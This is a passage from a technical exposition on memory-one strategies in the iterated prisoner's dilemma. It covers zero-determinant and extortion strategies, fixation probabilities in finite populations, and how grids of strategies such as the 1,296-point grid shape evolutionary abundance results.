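A strategy of this form is a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy. Its user unilaterally enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Bob's behaviour determines only where on that line the payoffs fall.

Three constants have to produce four entries, so most strategies aren't ZD strategies. In the donation game, the constants exist only if p_CC + p_DD = p_CD + p_DC. Every reactive strategy meets this condition. This is consistent with *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), which states that TFT and GTFT are ZD strategies and WSLS is not. With Axelrod's payoffs, the condition is 2(p_CD + p_DC − 1) = 3(p_CC − 1) + p_DD, and TFT is the only reactive strategy that meets it. For TFT, Ann's column is (0, −1, 1, 0), which is one fifth of (R,S,T,P) − (R,T,S,P), so she enforces equal payoffs for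 both players.

Another kind of ZD strategy, the equalizer, sets α to zero and so fixes the co-player's payoff. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, study the example (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which gives every co-player an average of exactly 2 with Axelrod's payoffs. If Bob always defects, he gets 2 and Ann gets 0.75. If he always cooperates, he still gets 2, but Ann gets 3.67. An equalizer can set the co-player's payoff anywhere from P to R. Players can't fix their own payoff, because the only strategy that solves the equations is (1,1,0,0), whose user repeats their first move forever without enforcing any payoff. According to Hilbe and colleagues, Boerlijst and others had already described equalizers in 1997.

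A player using an extortion strategy earns a surplus over P that is χ times the co-player's, for a fixed χ greater than 1. Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3 is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Against it, Bob does best by always cooperating, which earns him about 1.91, while Ann gets 3.73. Since P = 1, her surplus is 2.73, three times his 0.91. If two players using this strategy meet, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, so both surpluses are zero and both players earn P.

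Generous ZD strategies use R as the baseline for payoffs instead. If the pair earns less than R, the generous player bears more of the shortfall, and both players do best when they cooperate fully. Generous strategies have done better than extortionate ones in evolving populations.

### Akin's identity

Determinants turn out not to be necessary. Akin uses a simpler relation between Ann's strategy and the long-run distribution, and credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund:

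(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0

The first two terms add up to minus the rate at which Ann switches from cooperation to defection, and the last two add up to the rate at which she switches back. In the long run, the two rates must be equal, because she can't stop cooperating again before she has resumed.

The proof uses the change in Ann's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. In round n, she cooperates with probability v_CC(n) + v_CD(n). In round n + 1, she cooperates with probability v(n) · p, since p lists her chance of cooperating after each outcome. The change is therefore v(n) · (p − (1,1,0,0)). When we add these changes over many rounds, everything cancels except the first and last probabilities, so the total is at most 1 in absolute value. The average change per round therefore tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

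The argument doesn't depend on Bob's strategy, so the identity holds even if he remembers a thousand rounds or changes his approach during the game. The identity also yields the ZD relation. If p − (1,1,0,0) is a combination of the two payoff lists and a constant, multiplying it by v shows that the same combination of the average payoffs and the constant must be zero.

For (1,0,0,p), the identity reduces to v_CD = p v_DD, the equation from the example with ALLD, but now for every possible co-player. With Axelrod's payoffs and p = 0.6, substituting it into Bob's payoff gives

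Bob's payoff = 3 − 0.8 v_DD − 3 v_DC

No co-player can average more than 3 against this strategy, and one who averages exactly 3 must be cooperating in almost every round. For WSLS the corresponding formula is 3 − 3 v_DC, so Bob can earn 3 without cooperating if he avoids the rounds in which he alone cooperates. ALLD earns 3 this way and leaves the WSLS player with 0.5. Akin therefore calls the first strategy "good", and Hilbe and colleagues call it a partner strategy, while WSLS only forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

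### Longer memory against a memory-one opponent

Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory doesn't help against a fixed memory-one opponent. Suppose Ann uses a fixed memory-one strategy in an indefinitely repeated game. For any longer-memory strategy Bob might use, he also has a memory-one strategy that would produce the same long-run distribution of outcomes against Ann, and therefore the same payoffs for both players.

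To construct the equivalent strategy, one records how often Bob cooperates after each outcome. Suppose Ann tosses a coin every round and Bob plays tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after Ann has defected twice in a row. He always cooperates after Ann has cooperated. If Ann has just defected and Bob cooperated, Ann's move in the round before was cooperation in two cases out of three, so Bob cooperates next with probability 2/3. If both have just defected, Ann must also have defected in the round before, so Bob defects again. Against Ann, Bob is therefore equivalent to a player with (1, 2/3, 1, 0), and Bob and this player each cooperate in three quarters of all rounds.

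Bob can't do better by remembering more rounds, because Ann's next move depends only on the last outcome. Once he knows that outcome, he can't learn anything more about her next move from older rounds. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for players who learn an optimal reply to a memory-one opponent. They end up with a memory-one strategy even when they could use a longer memory. Press and Dyson added that changing his strategy from move to move doesn't help Bob either, because only his average response to each outcome affects the long-run result.

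Combined with a theorem by McAvoy and Nowak, this makes best replies easy to find. They showed that when only one of a player's four probabilities changes, the pair of payoffs moves along a straight line. The extremes therefore lie at the corners of the cube, which are the 16 deterministic strategies. Of these, 11 are enough to mark out every payoff pair that a co-player can reach against a given memory-one strategy whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. One of these 11 is therefore always a best reply to such a strategy, among strategies of any memory length. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* shows that against a player who reacts to the co-player's last n moves, the co-player can achieve a best reply by remembering only its own last n moves.

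### Why this does not settle contests in a population

The equivalent memory-one strategy depends on the opponent. Against a player who strictly alternates between cooperation and defection, Bob, playing tit-for-two-tats, never sees two defections in a row, so he always cooperates. After a round in which he cooperated and his co-player defected, he therefore cooperates with probability 1, compared with 2/3 against the coin-tosser, so the two opponents require different memory-one vectors. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) adds that the players may not learn which short-memory strategy was equivalent until after the game. This dependence on the opponent doesn't matter for a theorem about one pair of players, but a player in a population has to use the same strategy against several kinds of opponents.

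Glynatsi and Knight tested this in 152 trials. In each, they drew two memory-one opponents at random and searched for the memory-one strategy with the highest average payoff against both. They then did the same for a strategy with 17 probabilities, whose user also remembers the opponent's first two moves. The longer-memory strategy never did worse than the memory-one strategy and often did better. The opening moves give some information about which of the two opponents the player is facing. A player with a single known opponent doesn't need this information. The search for the 17 probabilities was numerical and may have missed better strategies, so it is more likely to understate the advantage than to exaggerate it.

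The theorem also requires at least one of the two players to have a memory of one round. When two longer-memory players meet, neither has to behave like a memory-one player, and such meetings become common as soon as a longer-memory mutant starts to spread. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, express a mutant strategy's advantage in a large population as

f × (A − B) + (1 − f) × (C − D)

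where f is the mutants' share of the population, A is what mutants earn from each other, B is what residents earn from mutants, C is what mutants earn from residents, and D is what residents earn from each other. If the residents use a memory-one strategy, the Press–Dyson result limits C to what some memory-one mutant could earn. It places no such limit on A, nor does it guarantee that one memory-one strategy can achieve both a high C and a high A.

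A strategy that loses to another head-to-head can still replace it in a population by earning more against copies of itself. In Adami and Hintze's example, the equalizer player beats the WSLS player by 2.45 to 2. But WSLS players earn 3 against each other, while equalizer players earn only 2, so the WSLS players take over the population.

Lee and colleagues built a strategy to exploit this gap. In the first ten rounds against each opponent, its users work out that opponent's four probabilities and check whether the opponent plays as they would. They then cooperate with their own kind and choose their reply to everyone else based on how common their own kind seems to be. In simulated populations of 100 with a 5% error rate, a single such player took over a population of ALLC players in 58% of runs, ALLD players in 5.5% and WSLS players in about 2%. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage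 would succeed in 1%. None of the six memory-one strategies tested took over a population that used the new strategy. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a few extra rounds of memory with one partner, because the strategy's users also combine what they learn from all their games.

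## How strategies replace one another in a population

The payoffs for every pair of strategies form a table. To predict which strategies a population will use, researchers combine this table with a rule for how players change strategy. The simplest rules assume an infinite population, where chance has no effect. In a finite population, a strategy can die out by chance even if its users earn more than other players, or take over even if they earn less.

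### Infinite populations

The standard rule for an infinite population is the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄)

where x_i is the share of players who use strategy i, π_i is their average payoff, and π̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its users earn more than average and shrinks when they earn less. What they earn depends on whom they meet, so growth can stop or reverse as the mix changes.

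With two strategies, A and B, the outcome depends on four payoffs: a for A against A, b for A against B, c for B against A, and d for B against B. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) distinguish four cases in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. The examples use Axelrod's payoffs and assume error-free play, and "extortion" is Press and Dyson's strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

| Case | Condition | Outcome | Example (A and B) | a, b, c, d |
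|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | a < c and b < d | B takes over from any mixture | ALLC and ALLD | 3, 0, 5, 1 |
| Bistability | a > c and b < d | The starting mixture decides which one takes over | (1,0,0,0.6) and ALLD | 3, 0.625, 2.5, 1 |
| Coexistence | a < c and b > d | A stable mixture | Extortion and ALLC | 1, 3.73, 1.91, 3 |
| Neutrality | a = c and b = d | The shares never change | TFT and ALLC | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

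In the second and third cases, A and B earn the same when A's share is

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

For extortion and ALLC, x* is 4/9. Extortionists score well when there are many cooperators to exploit and badly when they mostly meet each other, so the population settles at four extortionists for every five unconditional cooperators. For (1,0,0,0.6) and ALLD, x* is 3/7, and it is a tipping point: (1,0,0,0.6) spreads above that share and declines below it. Zhang and colleagues use a generation-by-generation version of the equation, which multiplies each strategy's share by its payoff and divides by the population's average payoff. If 40% of players use (1,0,0,0.6), they score 1.575 against the defectors' 1.6, and the strategy's share falls to 39.6% in the next generation. If 50% use it, they score 1.81 against 1.75, and its share rises to 50.9%.

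Replicator dynamics can't describe a long succession of strategies, because a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero and no new strategies appear. A population of defectors also returns to pure defection every time a few (1,0,0,0.6) players enter it.

### Learners and role models

Finite-population models add mutation and chance. In Zhang and colleagues' model, everyone plays everyone else, and then one randomly chosen player, the learner, may change strategy. With a small probability μ the learner mutates, which means picking a strategy at random from the whole set. Otherwise the learner compares payoffs with a second random player, the role model, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

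1/(1 + exp(−β(role model's payoff − learner's payoff)))

The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, the learner has a 50% chance of copying the role model, whatever their payoffs. At very high β, the learner copies anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less. At β = 1, the value in Zhang and colleagues' contests, the learner has a 73% chance of copying a role model who earns one point more and a 27% chance of copying one who earns one point less.

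Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took this function from statistical physics, where β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. They showed that the process approaches replicator dynamics when the population is very large and selection is weak. Baek and colleagues use a different rule, the Moran process, in which one player dies at random and another player's offspring replaces it. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. The calculations have the same form for both rules.

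Papers differ in how they calculate a player's payoff. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco add up the payoffs from all of a player's games, while others take the average over the N − 1 co-players. In a population of 100, adding makes every payoff difference 99 times as large as averaging does, which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 99. Zhang and colleagues write that players "accumulate" payoffs, which could mean either. The calculations below use averages.

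### The chance that a mutant takes over

Suppose a population consists of one mutant and N − 1 residents, and no further mutation occurs. The number of mutants, i, then moves up or down by one at a time until it reaches 0 or N. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that it reaches N.

For i to change, the learner and the role model must use different strategies. A resident learner with a mutant role model is exactly as likely as the reverse, so only the adoption probabilities favour one direction. Dividing the chance of a step down by the chance of a step up gives

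γ_i = exp(−β(π_M(i) − π_R(i)))

where π_M(i) and π_R(i) are the payoffs of mutants and residents when there are i mutants.

Let φ_i be the chance of a takeover from i mutants, so that φ_0 = 0, φ_N = 1 and φ_1 = ρ. Each φ_i is the average of its values after the next step, weighted by the chance of each step. Traulsen and Hauert rearrange this condition into

φ_(i+1) − φ_i = γ_i (φ_i − φ_(i−1))

The first difference, φ_1 − φ_0, is ρ. The second is therefore ργ_1, the third is ργ_1γ_2, and so on. All N differences together must add up to 1, so

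ρ = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1))

If the mutants earn the same as the residents, every γ_i is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Without selection, each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy eventually fills the population. A fixation probability above 1/N means that selection favours the mutant overall.

A mutant strategy often fails to take over even when its users earn more than the residents. With N = 100 and β = 1, the probability of takeover is 1.6% if the mutants always earn 0.01 more than the residents and 0.6% if they always earn 0.01 less. A constant advantage of a full point raises it to only 63%, because the first few mutants may switch back before the strategy has spread.

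Selection can also favour a mutant that has no advantage at first. Baek and colleagues found a fixation probability of 0.013 for a single TFT player among 99 ALLD players in a donation game. TFT players start to gain once drift produces a second one.

### ALLD against (1,0,0,0.6)

Strategy (1,0,0,0.6) was the most abundant in Zhang and colleagues' grid when ADCO was absent. Let i be the number of its users in a population of 100, with everyone else using ALLD. Nobody plays against themselves, so without errors the average payoffs are

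(1,0,0,0.6): (3(i − 1) + 0.625(100 − i))/99

ALLD: (2.5i + (99 − i))/99

The first minus the second is (0.875i − 39.5)/99, which is negative up to i = 45 and positive from i = 46. Each strategy therefore resists invasion by the other when it is common. A single (1,0,0,0.6) player among defectors earns 0.39 less than they do, and a single defector among (1,0,0,0.6) players earns 0.48 less than they do.

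To take over, a mutant's strategy has to spread against selection until the population passes the tipping point. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* compares this to a particle that random fluctuations carry over an energy barrier. For β = 1, the height of the barrier is the sum of the payoff disadvantages on the way up. It is 8.8 for (1,0,0,0.6), which must grow from 1 player to 46, and 13.1 for ALLD, which must grow from 1 to 55. Each height appears as an exponent in the largest terms of the fixation formula. The results are

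(1,0,0,0.6) takes over from ALLD: ρ = 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 178,000

ALLD takes over from (1,0,0,0.6): ρ = 8.0 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 12.5 million

Both probabilities are far below the neutral value of 1 in 100, but the first is 70 times the second. If these were the only two strategies and mutations were very rare, the population would spend 98.6% of its time playing (1,0,0,0.6).

The ratio of the two fixation probabilities has a simple form. With average payoffs, it is

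ρ_A/ρ_B = exp((β/2)((N − 2)(a − d) − N(c − b)))

The difference a − d is how much better A players do with each other than B players do with each other. The difference c − b is how much more B earns than A when the two meet. Here these are 2 and 1.875, so the margin is small, and errors can reverse it. Zhang and colleagues set the error rate at 0.1% when comparing payoffs between selected strategies, but at 1% in their population contests. Recalculating all four payoffs gives:

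| | No errors | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0.6) against itself | 3 | 2.987 | 2.878 |
| (1,0,0,0.6) against ALLD | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0.660 |
| ALLD against (1,0,0,0.6) | 2.5 | 2.499 | 2.493 |
| ALLD against itself | 1 | 1.003 | 1.030 |
| Number of (1,0,0,0.6) players needed to earn more than ALLD | 46 | 46 | 52 |
| Chance that one (1,0,0,0.6) player takes over | 1 in 178,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 578,000 |
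| Chance that one ALLD player takes over | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 7.8 million | 1 in 190,000 |
| Share of time with (1,0,0,0.6) | 98.6% | 97.5% | 24.8% |

At an error rate of 1%, ALLD is three times as likely to cross the barrier as (1,0,0,0.6). Most of the change comes from the payoff of (1,0,0,0.6) against itself, because two players using it need several rounds to recover from each error. The same would be true if players added up their payoffs, but the barriers would then be 99 times as high, and neither strategy would replace the other in any realistic time.

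The strategy (1,0,0,0.6) can be the most abundant of the 1,296 strategies in the grid and still lose a two-strategy contest with ALLD under the same settings. Its abundance depends on all the ways a population can reach or leave it, and switching directly to it from ALLD or back is one of the slowest.

"Dominance" can mean several things. In the strict sense, a dominant strategy earns more in every mixture, as ALLD does against ALLC. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker definition, in which the dominant strategy wins from the larger range of starting mixtures in an infinite population. By that definition, (1,0,0,0.6) dominates ALLD even at 1% errors, because it wins whenever it starts with more than 49% of the population. In a population of 100, however, ALLD has the better chance of taking over. The two criteria disagree because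 players in a finite population can't play against themselves, which matters more for (1,0,0,0.6) because its users depend on meeting each other.

When two strategies each resist invasion by the other, calling one dominant means only that it has the better chance of taking over. Takeovers are rare in both directions. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* reports that, in the Moran process, successful takeovers take equally long on average in either direction.

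### From fixation probabilities to abundances

With more than two strategies, exact calculations are possible if mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next appears. The population then almost always uses a single strategy, called the resident. The next resident depends only on the present one, so the sequence of residents is a Markov chain with one state per strategy.

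If there are n strategies and all mutations are equally likely, the next mutant has strategy k with probability 1/(n − 1). Baek and colleagues therefore write the probability of moving from resident j to resident k as

m_jk = ρ(k, j)/(n − 1)

where ρ(k, j) is the fixation probability of a k mutant among j residents. The chance that the resident stays is 1 minus the sum of these probabilities. As with the outcomes of a repeated game, solving ξ = ξm gives the stationary distribution, and its entries are the strategies' abundances. The average cooperation rate is then the rate at which each strategy cooperates with itself, weighted by its abundance.

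For the grid of 1,296 strategies, this takes 1,678,320 fixation probabilities, one for each ordered pair. The factor 1/(n − 1) is 1/1,295. At 1% errors, an average of about 750 million mutants would appear in an ALLD population before (1,0,0,0.6) replaced it directly. For a particular neutral strategy, the average would be only about 130,000, so a defecting population is much more likely to change through mutants that do no worse than the residents.

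Zhang and colleagues' formula for the chain uses the fixation probabilities without the factor 1/(n − 1). This doesn't affect the abundances, because multiplying every probability of leaving a state by the same constant changes how fast the population moves between residents but not the share of time it spends with each. With hundreds of strategies, though, the fixation probabilities in a row of the transition matrix can add up to more than 1, so the factor is needed to make the entries valid probabilities.

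Strategies' long-run abundances can change when some mutations are more likely than others. In *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved that a Markov chain between single-strategy populations gives the correct long-run distribution as mutation rates approach zero. They illustrated the effect of unequal mutation rates with three strategies that each resist invasion by the other two. In a population of 10 with equal mutation rates, the strategies' abundances were 72%, 6% and 22%. When players of the second strategy mutated a hundred times less often, its abundance rose to 87%, with payoffs unchanged.

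Equal mutation rates are a strong assumption for memory-one strategies because they make a jump from ALLD to ALLC as likely as a small change in one of the four probabilities. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other plausible patterns of mutation for reciprocal strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found less cooperation than with equal rates. The abundances of strategies on a grid therefore depend on how mutants arise as well as on how well the strategies play.

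In large populations, the chain tends to concentrate on one strategy. The exponent in the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B grows roughly in proportion to the population size N, so even a slight advantage for A eventually makes the ratio very large. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), this is why the cooperation rate in some sets of two or three strategies approaches either 0 or 1 as N grows.

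### When mutations are rare enough

How small μ has to be depends on the game. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) requires μ to be far below 1/N², or 1 in 10,000 for a population of 100. In *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011), Wu, Gokhale and colleagues proved that a rate well below 1/(N ln N), or about 1 in 460 for N = 100, is enough for two strategies that don't coexist.

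The error is half the sum of the differences between the true and approximate probabilities of all population states. Without selection, in a population of N = 100, the error is at most about 4,100μ, so a mutation rate μ of 2 in a million keeps it below 1%. Higher rates may also keep it below 1%, because this bound is conservative.

When strategies can coexist, the mutation rate μ must be far lower, because selection keeps returning the population to a mixture of them. Wu and colleagues found that μ must be below about e^(−N)/√N, which is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for N = 100. The exact exponent depends on the payoffs and on β, but the maximum rate always falls exponentially as the population grows.

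The rare-mutation limit can be very misleading for such a pair, as it is for extortion and ALLC. With N = 100, β = 1 and no errors, a single extortionist among unconditional cooperators has about an even chance of starting a lasting mixture. This mixture of about 45 extortionists and 55 cooperators then persists for roughly 6.5 billion learning steps on average before one strategy dies out. Even with a mutation rate of one in a million, the population would be mixed nearly all the time. The rare-mutation limit assumes that every mixture ends before the next mutation, so it puts the population at pure ALLC 99.9% of the time.

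Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem also shows that when μ is small, the population spends a share of time roughly proportional to μ with two strategies present, and a still smaller share with three or more. In the limit, a third strategy never arrives before one of the first two has taken over, so interactions among three or more strategies have no effect on the abundances. The chain can describe strategies A, B and C replacing one another in turn, but not all three persisting together, or a third affecting the competition between two others. To include such effects, researchers have to simulate the whole population, as Zhang and colleagues do for higher mutation rates.

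## Covering the four-dimensional space with a grid of strategies

Calculating abundances requires a finite list of strategies, but the cube of memory-one strategies contains infinitely many. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow each of the four probabilities only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 evenly spaced strategies and about 1.7 million ordered pairs of a resident and a mutant, few enough for a computer to calculate every fixation probability. The choice of values affects the results because it determines which mutants can appear and how often each kind does.

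### What the grid contains

| Strategies on the grid | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional (all four entries equal) | 6 | 6 |
| Deterministic (every entry 0 or 1) | 2⁴ | 16 |
| Reactive (p_CC = p_DC and p_CD = p_DD) | 6² | 36 |
| Always cooperating after mutual cooperation (p_CC = 1) | 6³ | 216 |
| At least one entry at 0 or 1 | 6⁴ − 4⁴ | 1,040 |
| No entry at 0 or 1 | 4⁴ | 256 |

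About 80% of the grid's strategies lie on the surface of the cube. A strategy drawn uniformly at random from the cube would almost never lie there, so the grid gives much more weight to extreme probabilities than uniform sampling does. Partner strategies all have p_CC = 1, which puts them on the surface, so uniform sampling would almost never produce one. With Axelrod's payoffs, 77 of the grid's strategies are partners.

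The grid has few strategies from other families and is a poor test of extortion. Only 55 of the 1,296 strategies are zero-determinant with Axelrod's payoffs, and only one of those, (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0), is extortionate. Without errors, it gives its user six times the co-player's surplus. Neither Press and Dyson's extortion strategy nor the random player is on the grid, because the six values don't include fractions such as 11/13 or 1/2.

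A finer grid would fill these gaps, but the number of strategies grows as the fourth power of the number of values used for each probability, and the number of strategy pairs grows as the eighth power.

| Step | Values per entry | Strategies | Ordered pairs | Share of strategies on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 240 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 81 | 6,480 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1,296 | 1.7 million | 80% |
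| 0.1 | 11 | 14,641 | 214 million | 55% |
| 0.05 | 21 | 194,481 | 38 billion | 33% |
| 0.01 | 101 | 104 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 8% |

Halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1 means computing 128 times as many fixation probabilities. At a step of 0.05, just storing them would take about 300 gigabytes. Longer memories are infeasible even with coarse steps, because the six values allowed by a step of 0.2 would give 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, memory-two strategies.

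The steps don't have to be equal. For one calculation, Baek and colleagues used steps of 0.1 and added the values 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, which makes 17⁴ = 83,521 strategies. They added these values because a strategy's success can change rapidly when its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, over distances similar to the error rate. They could use so many strategies because finding the one that very weak selection favours most doesn't require a fixation probability for every pair. They then ran a second search from the best grid point, this time without restricting it to the grid.

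### The control run

Before adding their longer-memory strategy, Zhang and colleagues let the 1,296 memory-one strategies compete on their own as a control. They used Axelrod's payoffs, a population of 100, an error rate of 1% and a selection strength of β = 1, and assumed rare mutations. Strategies resembling WSLS did best. The most abundant was (1,0,0,0.6), but the population played it only 11.5% of the time, and a few other strategies had similar shares.

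If all strategies had done equally well, each would have held the population 0.08% of the time, so the share held by (1,0,0,0.6) was about 150 times the average. That share is small only compared with those in contests between fewer strategies. Zhang and colleagues ran another contest with the same settings but just ten well-known memory-one strategies. GTFT with a forgiveness probability of 0.2 held the population 46.8% of the time, and GTFT with a probability of 0.4 held it 20.5% of the time. Both are also on the grid, but neither comes first there. The average cooperation rate was about 83% with the ten strategies and lower with the full grid.

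A short list of famous strategies can produce a different winner from a systematic grid. Researchers choose famous strategies because they did well in earlier studies, often against each other, and the list may leave out the mutants that would displace them.

### Why 0.6 can outlast 1

Two (1,0,0,0.6) players recover from errors more slowly than two WSLS players. But with Axelrod's payoffs, WSLS is exactly at the upper bound on p_DD, so errors give ALLD the advantage. At an error rate of 1%, two WSLS players average 2.951 each, while an ALLD player averages 2.985 against them. ALLD players also earn more from each other than WSLS players earn from them, so ALLD has the higher payoff in every mixture of the two.

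The table shows how the last entry of (1,0,0,p) affects the chance that a single mutant takes over. It uses the control run's settings and average payoffs. A neutral mutant would take over 1 time in 100.

| p | Payoff of two such players | Chance that one ALLD player takes over | Chance that one WSLS player takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WSLS) | 2.951 | 1 in 11 | – |
| 0.8 | 2.926 | 1 in 156 | 1 in 96 |
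| 0.6 | 2.878 | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 70 |
| 0.4 | 2.762 | 1 in 13 billion | 1 in 24 |
| 0.2 | 2.377 | 1 in 17 trillion | 1 in 5 |

At p = 0.6, ALLD mutants almost never succeed, and WSLS mutants do only slightly better than neutral ones. At p = 0.4, the population is even safer from ALLD, but it recovers slowly from errors, which gives more forgiving mutants a clear advantage. Baek and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Strategies of the form (1,0,0,x) resist both ALLC and ALLD if x is small enough, but when players make errors, a strategy with a higher last entry can invade, and ALLD can then exploit that strategy more easily.

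This explains why a value below 1 can do best, but it does not explain the exact share of 11.5%, which depends on all 1,295 possible mutants. It also does not show that 0.6 is the best value in the interval. A grid with steps of 0.1 would include (1,0,0,0.7), whose users recover faster from errors and lose to a single ALLD player only about 1 time in 2,900.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Axelrod's values put the same bound on p_DD as a donation game with b = 2c. When b is greater than 2c, WSLS resists ALLD if errors are rare, so there is less reason to lower p_DD.

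### Using only the corners

The coarsest grid contains only the 16 deterministic strategies. Baek and colleagues used the Moran process with intermediate selection to calculate each strategy's abundance in a donation game with b = 1, an error rate of 1% and a population of 100.

| Strategy | Abundance at c = 0.2 | Abundance at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 26.0% | 7.8% |
| ALLD | 10.9% | 26.6% |
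| GRIM | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| (0,0,0,1) | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| (0,1,0,0) | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| TFT | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| The other ten together | about 30% | about 20% |

When the cost of cooperation, c, is low, WSLS is the most abundant strategy, and its share can approach 100% under strong selection. When c is high, the population plays ALLD or GRIM almost half of the time. For very weak selection, Baek and colleagues calculated that ALLD becomes more abundant than WSLS once c exceeds about 0.46.

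Restricting players to the corners removes every strategy with an intermediate degree of forgiveness, including GTFT and (1,0,0,0.6). The effect on cooperation depends on which strategies remain. None of the four reactive corners sustains cooperation for long. When cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only slightly, reactive players cooperate more if they can choose any probability, because they can then use strategies like GTFT. Under the same condition, memory-one players cooperate more when restricted to the corners, because WSLS is a corner and the restriction removes the nearby strategies that could replace it.

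Researchers still use corners-only designs because they are simple and include several important strategies. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested another longer-memory strategy against all 16 corners in their 2025 work on coordinated reciprocity. Such a test can't show how a new strategy would perform against partly forgiving strategies such as (1,0,0,0.6).

### Drawing strategies at random

Random sampling doesn't need a fixed list of strategies. Baek and colleagues used a method introduced by Imhof and Nowak, which starts with a resident strategy and draws a mutant at random from the whole cube. The mutant replaces the resident with the probability given by the fixation formula, and the process repeats with a new mutant. After millions of mutants, each region's abundance is the share of steps in which the resident was in that region.

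Each step needs only one fixation probability, so the computing time depends on the number of mutants, not on the number of possible strategies. The results are random, however, and sampling a region that the population rarely visits may take a very long run. Baek and colleagues checked this method against grids with steps of 0.02 for reactive strategies, which gives 2,601 strategies, and 0.2 for memory-one strategies, which gives the same 1,296 strategies that Zhang and colleagues later used. Random sampling and the grids gave similar results when the grid was fine enough and the sampling long enough.

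At c = 0.2, the memory-one grid mostly produced play similar to WSLS. Players almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation, often cooperated after mutual defection, and mostly defected when only one player had cooperated. At c = 0.6, most residents tended to stay in mutual defection once it began.

When cooperating lowered a player's own payoff only slightly, memory-one players cooperated less with randomly sampled strategies than with the corner strategies. Baek and colleagues give two reasons. First, a continuous space contains mutants very close to WSLS that selection opposes only slightly. Some of them take over by chance, and ALLD can then replace them more easily than it could replace WSLS. Second, residents often use only an approximate version of WSLS, with p_DD below 1, so they recover more slowly from errors.

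Uniform draws are also biased, as the strategy (0,1,0,0) illustrates. Its users cooperate only after cooperating with a defector. In the limit of very weak selection, it was the most favoured memory-one strategy at intermediate costs, even though ALLD can easily invade it. If mutual cooperation yields 1, mutual defection yields c and errors are rare enough, residents who use it average (1 + 3c)/4. An ALLD mutant gets more, (1 + 3c)/3, but a mutant whose four probabilities are all above zero gets at most c, as it would among ALLD players. At c = 0.45, residents get 0.59, ALLD gets 0.78 and mutants with no zero probabilities get at most 0.45. Uniform draws almost never produce a probability of exactly zero, so mutants that could invade almost never appear. On the 1,296-point grid, ALLD is as likely to appear as any other mutant.

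Baek and colleagues also drew each probability from a U-shaped distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. About one draw in six then has all four entries within 0.01 of 0 or 1, compared with one in 6.25 million for uniform draws. At an error rate of 1%, the U-shaped distribution raised cooperation only slightly for most costs. At 0.01%, the increase was much larger, especially at intermediate costs. Successful residents had a p_CC just below 1 and small values for the other three entries. Steady defectors gained little from them because p_DD was small, but the residents still cooperated with each other much of the time, because their high p_CC meant that cooperation rarely broke down. A grid with steps of 0.2 can't represent such strategies, because it has no values between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. Nowak also favours values near 0 and 1 when drawing mutants, and found that uniform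 draws made evolution much less likely to reach the maximum payoff.

*Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010) instead treats the four probabilities as genes that offspring inherit and mutations change. The study placed 1,024 players on a 32 × 32 lattice. The offspring that replaced dead players came either from anywhere in the population or only from neighbouring sites. The successful strategies differed greatly from the known deterministic ones and depended on the mutation rate, the replacement rate and the population structure. When offspring stayed local, selection on p_CD and p_DC was weaker, because players in a uniform cluster rarely used those probabilities except at its boundary.

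### Complete classes in tournaments

Another way to avoid a hand-picked list is to include every deterministic strategy that uses a given amount of memory. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such a set a complete class. Their class memory(X,Y) contains every strategy that uses the player's own last X moves and the co-player's last Y moves. They count different opening moves as different strategies, so the size of a class is

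2^max(X,Y) × 2^(2^(X+Y))

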